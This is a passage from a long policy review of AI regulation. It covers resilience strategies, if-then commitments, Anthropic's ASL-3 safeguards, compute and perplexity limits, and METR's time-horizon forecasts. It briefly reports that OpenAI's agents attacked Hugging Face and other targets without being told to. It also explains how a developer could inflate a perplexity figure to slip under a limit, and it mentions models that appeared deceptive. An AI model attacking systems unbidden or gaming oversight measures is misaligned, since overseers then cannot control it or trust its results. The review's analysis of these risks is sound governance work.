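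It is much harder to learn from experience with social media than with transport. People blame social media's recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but it is extremely hard to trace a particular harm to a particular design, and the evidence is still contested after years of research. Regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. For the second group, waiting for observed harm could mean waiting indefinitely unless someone collects better evidence than news reports provide.

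The same view supports acting now where harm is already visible. A review of the essay in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that its argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

### What to do in the meantime

Narayanan and Kapoor call their programme **resilience**, meaning the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They divide it into four parts:

- *Protecting society in general*, including the free press and fair labour markets.
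- *Building the capacity to respond*, through research funding, transparency requirements for developers and more technical experts in government.
- *Preparing specific defences*, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI.
- *Spreading power and access*, through open models, competition and more than one regulator.

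They call the first three policies "no regret" because those policies help however AI develops. The fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

Their May 2026 essay recommends giving schools, hospitals and power grids the AI-assisted security testing that technology companies already have. It also recommends that governments make biological attacks harder by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that they find the gaps before attackers do. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

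Much of this list overlaps with what Casper and colleagues propose. The two camps disagree mainly about whether a government may block or delay a model before it has done harm.

Resilience is hard to build because many people have to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of hospitals and small firms have to act on the advice they receive. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government isn't known for doing this well, and they think this weakness explains why restricting a handful of companies looks so tempting. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND also argues for making resilience central to national strategy.

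Defences take time to build, so someone has to decide which attacks to prepare for before they happen, and capability trends help with that decision. If models are improving faster at finding software flaws than at helping with biology, protecting hospital computers should probably come first. On this view, a trend can justify spending on defence even when it isn't enough to justify stopping a release.

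### Failures that nobody could learn from

These arguments depend on society surviving its mistakes, and it may not survive the engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI that worry Amodei. Narayanan and Kapoor give one reply for misuse and another for AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

Proponents of waiting argue that a disaster caused by misuse requires several steps, most of which have nothing to do with AI. A would-be bioterrorist has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and acquire practical skill, and governments can obstruct each of these now. Restricting models puts all the protection in one place, and it fails if someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. A society that relied on it will then have few other defenses. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but it is less persuasive against combining them with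 obstacles at the other steps, because even a few months' delay is valuable if defenders use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of losing control of AI speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, they resolved the uncertainty by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations won't give an AI system important responsibilities until it has behaved well in less important ones. For example, an organisation would not give more responsibility to a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry.

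The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and others counts against this last argument, since nobody had told those agents to attack anything. An AI system that can break into computers may not need anyone to give it access. But the attack did little damage and people learned from it, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to improve. We can't know from this incident whether the next failure will be as mild. The comparison with the asteroid YR4 is also limited, because AI models improve while researchers study them and the asteroid did not change while astronomers measured it.

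### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say they wrote their 2025 predictions partly to test whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. In two fairly specific predictions, they said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also named the speed of adoption as a key measure, because regulators might act too late if AI spread very quickly through important work. Their case against restricting cyber capabilities holds only while automated flaw-finding helps defenders more than attackers.

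By 2026 they were paying more attention to AI that automates AI research, known as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

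In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation that will test AI systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they say they want "early warnings of AI's potential impacts". They think most existing tests are too narrow because those tests use tasks where success is easy to check. In their own first test, leading AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test with better models.

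Amodei believes that AI is already greatly speeding up AI research, so the two sides disagree about whether the discontinuity has begun, but they agree on what to measure. Like METR, Narayanan and his colleagues now watch a capability to get a warning before the harm, although the two groups trust different tests. Narayanan's group has not said which test results should lead to which policy changes, so a government that followed its advice would still have to decide whether a warning was strong enough to act on.

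## The case for rules agreed in advance

Regulators have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to act on, whether they follow capability trends or wait for harm. By the time the evidence arrives, a company may have a finished model to sell and rivals close behind it. Supporters of if-then rules want to decide what evidence is enough before anyone knows which company the decision will hurt.

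Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, gave the fullest early account of rules agreed in advance in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He had helped METR develop the idea the year before. In his version, if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until they are. Companies adopted such rules voluntarily at first, but Karnofsky thought regulation would eventually have to enforce them.

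### The parts of a rule

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. It has five parts:

- **Indicator.** Ideally, novices would try to build a weapon with the model's help while a control group tried without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so testers use substitutes, ranging from laboratory work with a harmless stand-in to written questions about biology.
- **Threshold.** Karnofsky calls this a "tripwire". A model crosses it when its advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice he has in mind went to college and has perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.
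- **Margin for measurement error.** Tests can miss an ability that better prompting would bring out. Most tests are also easier than the real task, so a low score is reassuring but a high score proves little. The rule can therefore take effect when a model seems close to the threshold.
- **Action.** The developer may offer the model only in forms that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. If it can't do both, it must not release the model or even keep it.
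- **Condition for lifting the restriction.** The developer can go ahead once both safeguards work.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a rule that requires safeguards only if a test finds the dangerous ability. Suppose testing costs 5 units, the safeguards cost 100, and a sceptic thinks there is a 2% chance that next year's model will have the ability. With a perfect test, the sceptic expects the rule to cost 7 units (5 for testing plus 2% of 100), compared with 100 for making the safeguards compulsory now. Someone who expects the ability to arrive soon can also accept the rule, because it requires the safeguards once the ability appears.

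If the margin for error means the rule also takes effect for 30% of harmless models, the sceptic's expected loss under this compromise rises to 5 + 100 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30), or about 36 units. The quality of the tests therefore matters a great deal, and Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them.

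Narayanan and Kapoor would still object that such a rule restricts people because of expected harm. But if a legislature adopts it, the rule goes through normal lawmaking, which makes it less "extraordinary" in their sense than an emergency order. Karnofsky doesn't recommend such rules for every danger. He thinks risks that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that it may be best to notice them and react. In a follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he proposed six capabilities that might warrant their own rules.

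### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

The best-known use of such a rule came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then rules, and are modeled on the safety levels of biological laboratories.

Anthropic didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the policy requires the higher standard both for a model that reaches a threshold and for one that the company hasn't shown to be far enough below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, but felt it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". The risk was that the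 model would help a novice make a far more destructive weapon than they could alone. Anthropic later said that, because of better test scores, it was no longer confident that the model couldn't help people with basic scientific training in this way.

The safeguards had two parts. Separate AI classifiers monitored the model's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could use to run it without restrictions. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. The weights are so large that copying them out at that speed would take a long time, giving security staff a better chance of noticing.

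Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began building them anyway because it expected that models in the near future might. Anthropic used the capability trend to decide when to build the safeguards and test results to decide when to switch them on. A regulator could divide the work the same way, because a mistaken forecast would then waste some preparation but not block anyone's product.

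The case is weaker evidence about more burdensome rules. Anthropic said the classifiers needed only moderate extra computing power, though they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. It released the model on the day it activated the safeguards, so the case doesn't show whether it would have withheld a finished model if the safeguards weren't ready. The condition for lifting the safeguards was also loose. Anthropic said it "may remove or adjust" them if it found that the model was below the threshold, but set no date for deciding whether it was.

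It's also hard to tell whether this warning was correct. If nobody ever uses Claude Opus 4 to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need them.

### Compute thresholds, forecasts and alerts in the EU

Regulators have mostly used an easier indicator, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, so the rule gives more notice than any test of the finished model could.

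The drawback of a computation threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's Chinese report on the disclosure, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule with the old American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed some of the most capable models in the world. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws largely assumed that models became more capable through larger training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

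Toh and Jain recommend scrutinizing any model that took a large amount of computation to train, though models that took less could still be scrutinized. Tests for dangerous capabilities would then determine how strictly the most powerful models are controlled.

European rules supplement the compute threshold in two ways. The first is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A signatory defines tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not reached. It then estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates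 or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions.

The other is Article 90 of the Act, which lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel has to describe the facts and give its reasons. The European Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model. It may also put the model in the systemic-risk category, even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

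Neither the forecasting duty nor the alert is a complete if-then rule. A forecast that a dangerous tier is six months away restricts nobody, and an alert allows the Commission to act but doesn't require it to. The forecasting duty is still useful because it takes little effort and draws on what developers know about their unreleased models, and the AI Office can later compare each forecast with what happened. Its weakness is that developers define their own tiers, so a company could describe a tier too vaguely for anyone to tell when a model had reached it.

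### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different indicator. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should compare their models by **perplexity**, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In September he had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

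To calculate perplexity, a tester runs the model on a passage and records the probability p that it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and the perplexity is e raised to that power. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the passage better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

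OpenAI measured its models on its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. A model at 0.76 isn't far from that range, since the loss has been falling by about 0.16 a year since early 2026 (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

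Pachocki suggested that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal for successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of steps, with safeguards required before each one. Pachocki's proposal has an indicator, an action and the outline of a condition for lifting the limit, but it still needs a numerical threshold, a margin for error and a definition of the milestone.

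Perplexity has one clear advantage over training computation, because it stays the same if a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. Much of the model's ability can come from this second stage.

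凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined capability score that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which differ little in perplexity although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

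Kaplan also fears that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training models.

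*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, from the AI Futures Project, had addressed this problem two days before Kaplan's reply. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call the unused progress an overhang. If a company breaks the limit, or everyone agrees to relax it, capabilities could jump back close to the original trend. They still favour the proposal, because an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained now. They would favour it more if it also limited research into better training methods. Pachocki himself had raised the objection that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of later training. Larsen and colleagues answer that this makes the limit incomplete, which is a reason to add others. This seems right as long as companies do add others, but a company that has accepted one demanding limit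 may feel that it has done enough.

### Thresholds that move

A rule agreed in advance is useful only if it's still in force when a model reaches the threshold, and company frameworks have a poor record on this.

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the policy's 14 May 2025 version contained no public definition of ASL-4, although Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. The May version also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

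Other changes concern what happens after a model crosses a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards were not ready, reasoning that a pause by one company would not help if less careful ones carried on. Karnofsky anticipated this problem in 2024 and suggested that early commitments include "escape clauses" for it. But such clauses apply when competition is fierce, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

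A company can also avoid having to rewrite a threshold by leaving it vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Several companies judged risk relative to their competitors, so standards across the industry could slip without any company breaking its own rules. The scores cover only the written frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do.

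The best reply is that some of these changes were probably improvements. Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two, and Amodei's complaint that minor items took up 95% of the compliance effort suggests that some did. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* unintentionally supports this reply. It describes a hypothetical 2020 rule under which companies would pause if an AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share human values. Models have since done such things, so the post argues that companies should pause as if they had agreed to the rule. A sceptic could answer that the rule would have stopped development at models too weak to do much harm.

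However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a company's framework, because companies often don't explain their changes. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish change logs with reasons. California's SB 53 partly does this by requiring a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and justify the change. The law also allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but a company that expects to violate its framework can still weaken it first, as long as it publishes a justification.

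A regulator can prevent this by setting the threshold itself. It would need to revise the threshold from time to time, and companies would lobby it when it did. One protection would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change, so that no company could gain by asking for an exception when its model is almost finished.

### When the indicator becomes a target

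The other main objection is that an indicator may stop working once restrictions depend on it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. For example, a company subject to a limit based on perplexity would want its model to score badly, and could easily make it do so.

Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It can still be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite.

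A smaller distortion would be harder to spot. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a company has a model at 0.69. The company could train the model to reserve 2% of its probability for a nonsense symbol that never appears in the test text. The probability of every real token then falls by 2%, which adds −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, to the log-perplexity. The model now measures 0.71 and is within the limit. If the company's software discards the symbol, users won't notice a difference. Kaplan likewise argues that companies could easily worsen their loss figures without making their models weaker.

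A capability test can fail in the same way if a developer makes little effort to get a model's best performance. Karnofsky would require skilled researchers to make a serious effort. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training methods and data, and to try retraining a suspicious model to recover hidden ability. They concede that some cases would be unclear, such as when a company changes how it divides text into tokens for reasons of its own. They expect auditors to catch the most blatant gaming, after which companies could amend the standard.

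Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using four indicators makes gaming harder only if crossing any one of them triggers the rule, because if all four had to cross, a company could avoid the rule by holding down just one. But a rule that any indicator can trigger will raise more false alarms. If each indicator gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet periods, independently of the others, at least one will do so in 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of those periods. The real figure would probably be lower because the indicators tend to move together.

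All of these remedies depend on access to the company's systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of audit and say that only the highest could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper recommends the first level, the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the first two levels, auditors can check many of a developer's claims but must still take some on trust.

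## How well AI capabilities can be forecast

Regulators who act on a trend rely on a forecast, and the three views differ on how far to trust one. Amodei expects models to reach critical levels soon enough to justify slowing down now. Narayanan and Kapoor trust forecasts of benchmark results, but not predictions of harm based on those results. Karnofsky's if-then rules depend least on forecasts. If the final decision depends on a test, a forecast date that is too early leads only to some premature preparation, though one that is too late can leave the safeguards unfinished.

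### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduces METR's five-step method for measuring time horizons.

1. METR times people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts at each task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
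2. It runs the model six times on every task and checks whether any of the successes came from cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the 50% point. When t equals h the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the time horizon.
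5. It plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and draws a straight line through the points. A line that rises by two doublings a year means a doubling time of six months.

If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1, the curve gives it a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes, so anyone making a safety argument should state which success rate they are using.

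The 50% success rate is an average across tasks on which results vary widely. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that might take a freelancer two hours and someone who already knew the code much less.

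### Running out of hard tasks

The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except for the last two rows, which come from Cotra and Faisal.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
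| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about a working week | |

The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the estimate, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it is more than five times. The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the models failed. A logistic curve is easy to place when a model succeeds on the short tasks and fails on the long ones. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and its position depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

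METR had expected this, and in January 2026 it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, although people had completed and timed only five of the 31. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost all of its tasks. From May, METR marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

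The November 2026 results use a new set of much longer tasks, so METR can again find work that the best models fail. But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so a "one-week" horizon is less certain than a "one-hour" horizon was in early 2025.

Models do worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough. The best, from Claude Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them.

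Smaller choices also affect the estimates. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. A correction to the curve-fitting in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). *How to game the METR plot* notes that in the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon was 59 minutes, even though it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

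Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for such errors. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line on the logarithmic plot up or down without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time.

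An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If horizons really doubled five times in two years, but METR overestimated the human times of the longest tasks by a factor of two, it would count six doublings and report a doubling time of 4 months instead of 4.8. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. These errors are more of a worry now than in 2025 because reliance on estimated times has grown.

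### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, it reaches H after

d × log₂(H/H₀) months.

H₀ is 40 hours, or one working week, the figure METR reported on 20 November 2026. The table compares the latest doubling time, 3.6 months, with the 2019 to 2025 average of about 7 months, assuming each stays fixed.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Date if d = 3.6 months | Date if d = 7 months |
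|---|---|---|---|
| **Working month (160 hours)** | 2.0 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| **Working quarter (500 hours)** | 3.6 | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| **Working year (2,000 hours)** | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |

The two dates are 7 months apart for the first target and 19 months apart for the last, because the gap grows with every doubling. An error in today's horizon would change the dates less. If the true figure were 2.3 times higher or lower, every date in the fast column would move by about four months. This is mildly good news for regulators, because the nearest milestones are the most urgent and their dates are uncertain by months rather than years. But a law that takes three years to pass depends on the forecast in the bottom row, which is the least certain.

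### What the older trend would have predicted

The same formula can be tested on the past year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and a working week is 7.5 times that, or 2.9 doublings. *Time Horizon 1.1* offered three doubling times, depending on where the trend line started:

- 196 days, using models since 2019, which predicts a one-week horizon in June 2027;
- 131 days, using models since 2023, which predicts December 2026;
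- 89 days, using models since 2024, which predicts August 2026.

GPT-6 Astra reached that level in the autumn of 2026. A regulator who relied on the longest record would have predicted a date more than half a year too late, while forecasts from the two shorter records would have been off by only a few months. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.

The shortest record isn't always best. It has the fewest models, and part of the fast growth it shows may be an artefact. Fithian found that AI has hardly more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones, so models could cross this range with little improvement. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and about 2.3 of the 5.7 doublings between it and Claude Opus 4.5 fell in this range. But horizons kept growing about as fast in 2026, when they were well above 30 minutes, so the artefact can't be the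 whole explanation. *METR Time Horizons*, written when growth had reached tenfold a year, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

Pretraining loss, the measure behind OpenAI's proposed limit, shows a sharper break. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 OpenAI models for which they had data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.70, which is 0.06 below the model at 0.76. That drop would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A regulator who extrapolated the trend in January 2026 would therefore have expected those capabilities years later than the new rate implies.

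In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the break may be a one-off, with OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, then solving the problem and applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, has suggested the break may be a measurement artefact, as Don't Worry About the Vase reports. OpenAI used only a small sample of text, and it changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

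The break doesn't appear in every measure. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers have been trying to explain why two combined capability scores, ECI and MCI, stayed on trend when the loss did not. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a long answer, which loss doesn't capture because it scores one token at a time. An earlier speed-up, around the arrival of "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, also didn't appear in every measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found it in three of four, the exception being a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

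A third kind of break happens when a test has no trend to extend. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. By October GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to EconoTimes (2026). Nobody could have predicted this from the March scores. A percentage can't go below zero, so a model close to solving the puzzles and one far from solving them may both score 1%. Scores near 100% create a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes two more tests as saturated, one in research mathematics (98%) and one in exploiting software flaws (100%), and neither can now show much further improvement.

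A regulator who tracked only ARC-AGI-3 would have seen no reason for concern in spring and a test that models had nearly mastered by autumn. Tests are most useful for forecasting while models score in the middle of the range, and at this speed models may pass through that range in less than a year. Regulators therefore have good reason to follow several measures of different difficulty and to update the trend every few months.

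### The forecasters' record

Experienced AI forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that the time horizon would be no more than about 40 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a horizon of roughly that length with six weeks left in the year. The miss was larger for tasks that models do without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, a group of researchers predicted a horizon of 7 minutes on such tasks by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra came out within months of that data, and in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* the same researchers estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. They would not rule out anything from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model came close to saturating their tasks.

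Other forecasts have overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but METR's figure for GPT-5 that month was a little over two hours. These cases aren't a fair sample, because people are more likely to write about forecasts that missed badly.

Assessments of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, disagree sharply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that actual progress is several months ahead of the scenario. He cites METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably because AI now does much of the research. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October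 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the *AI 2027* scenario with the work that OpenAI's and Google's own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on that work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, and the *AI 2027* figures were more than 110 times longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam reconstructed some of the METR figures from another index, but METR itself has found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result.

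Both grades could be right, since AI that does short assignments quickly and cheaply enough can double the speed of research while failing at most long ones. Regulators should therefore forecast the specific ability that concerns them. A working cyberattack is easy to check, like the tasks in METR's original set, so the trend on those tasks may be a decent guide to hacking ability. It is a poorer guide to work that depends on judgement.

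Forecasts of more general AI disagree by decades. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In April and May of that year, a Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Beating top experts sounds harder, so the different definitions don't explain why the AI Futures Project's date is two decades earlier. The panel answered before the burst of progress in the second half of the year, which may explain some of the gap but surely not all.

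*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models, concludes that too few such forecasts have come due to know which forecasters to trust. It also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier from one edition to the next. Changing the wording of the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The review recommends that governments prepare for a range of dates and name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider. One of its examples is an AI that completes, on its own, software projects lasting several weeks. At the current doubling time, the 50% horizon would reach two weeks in about March 2027.

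### Predicting a sudden ability in a small model

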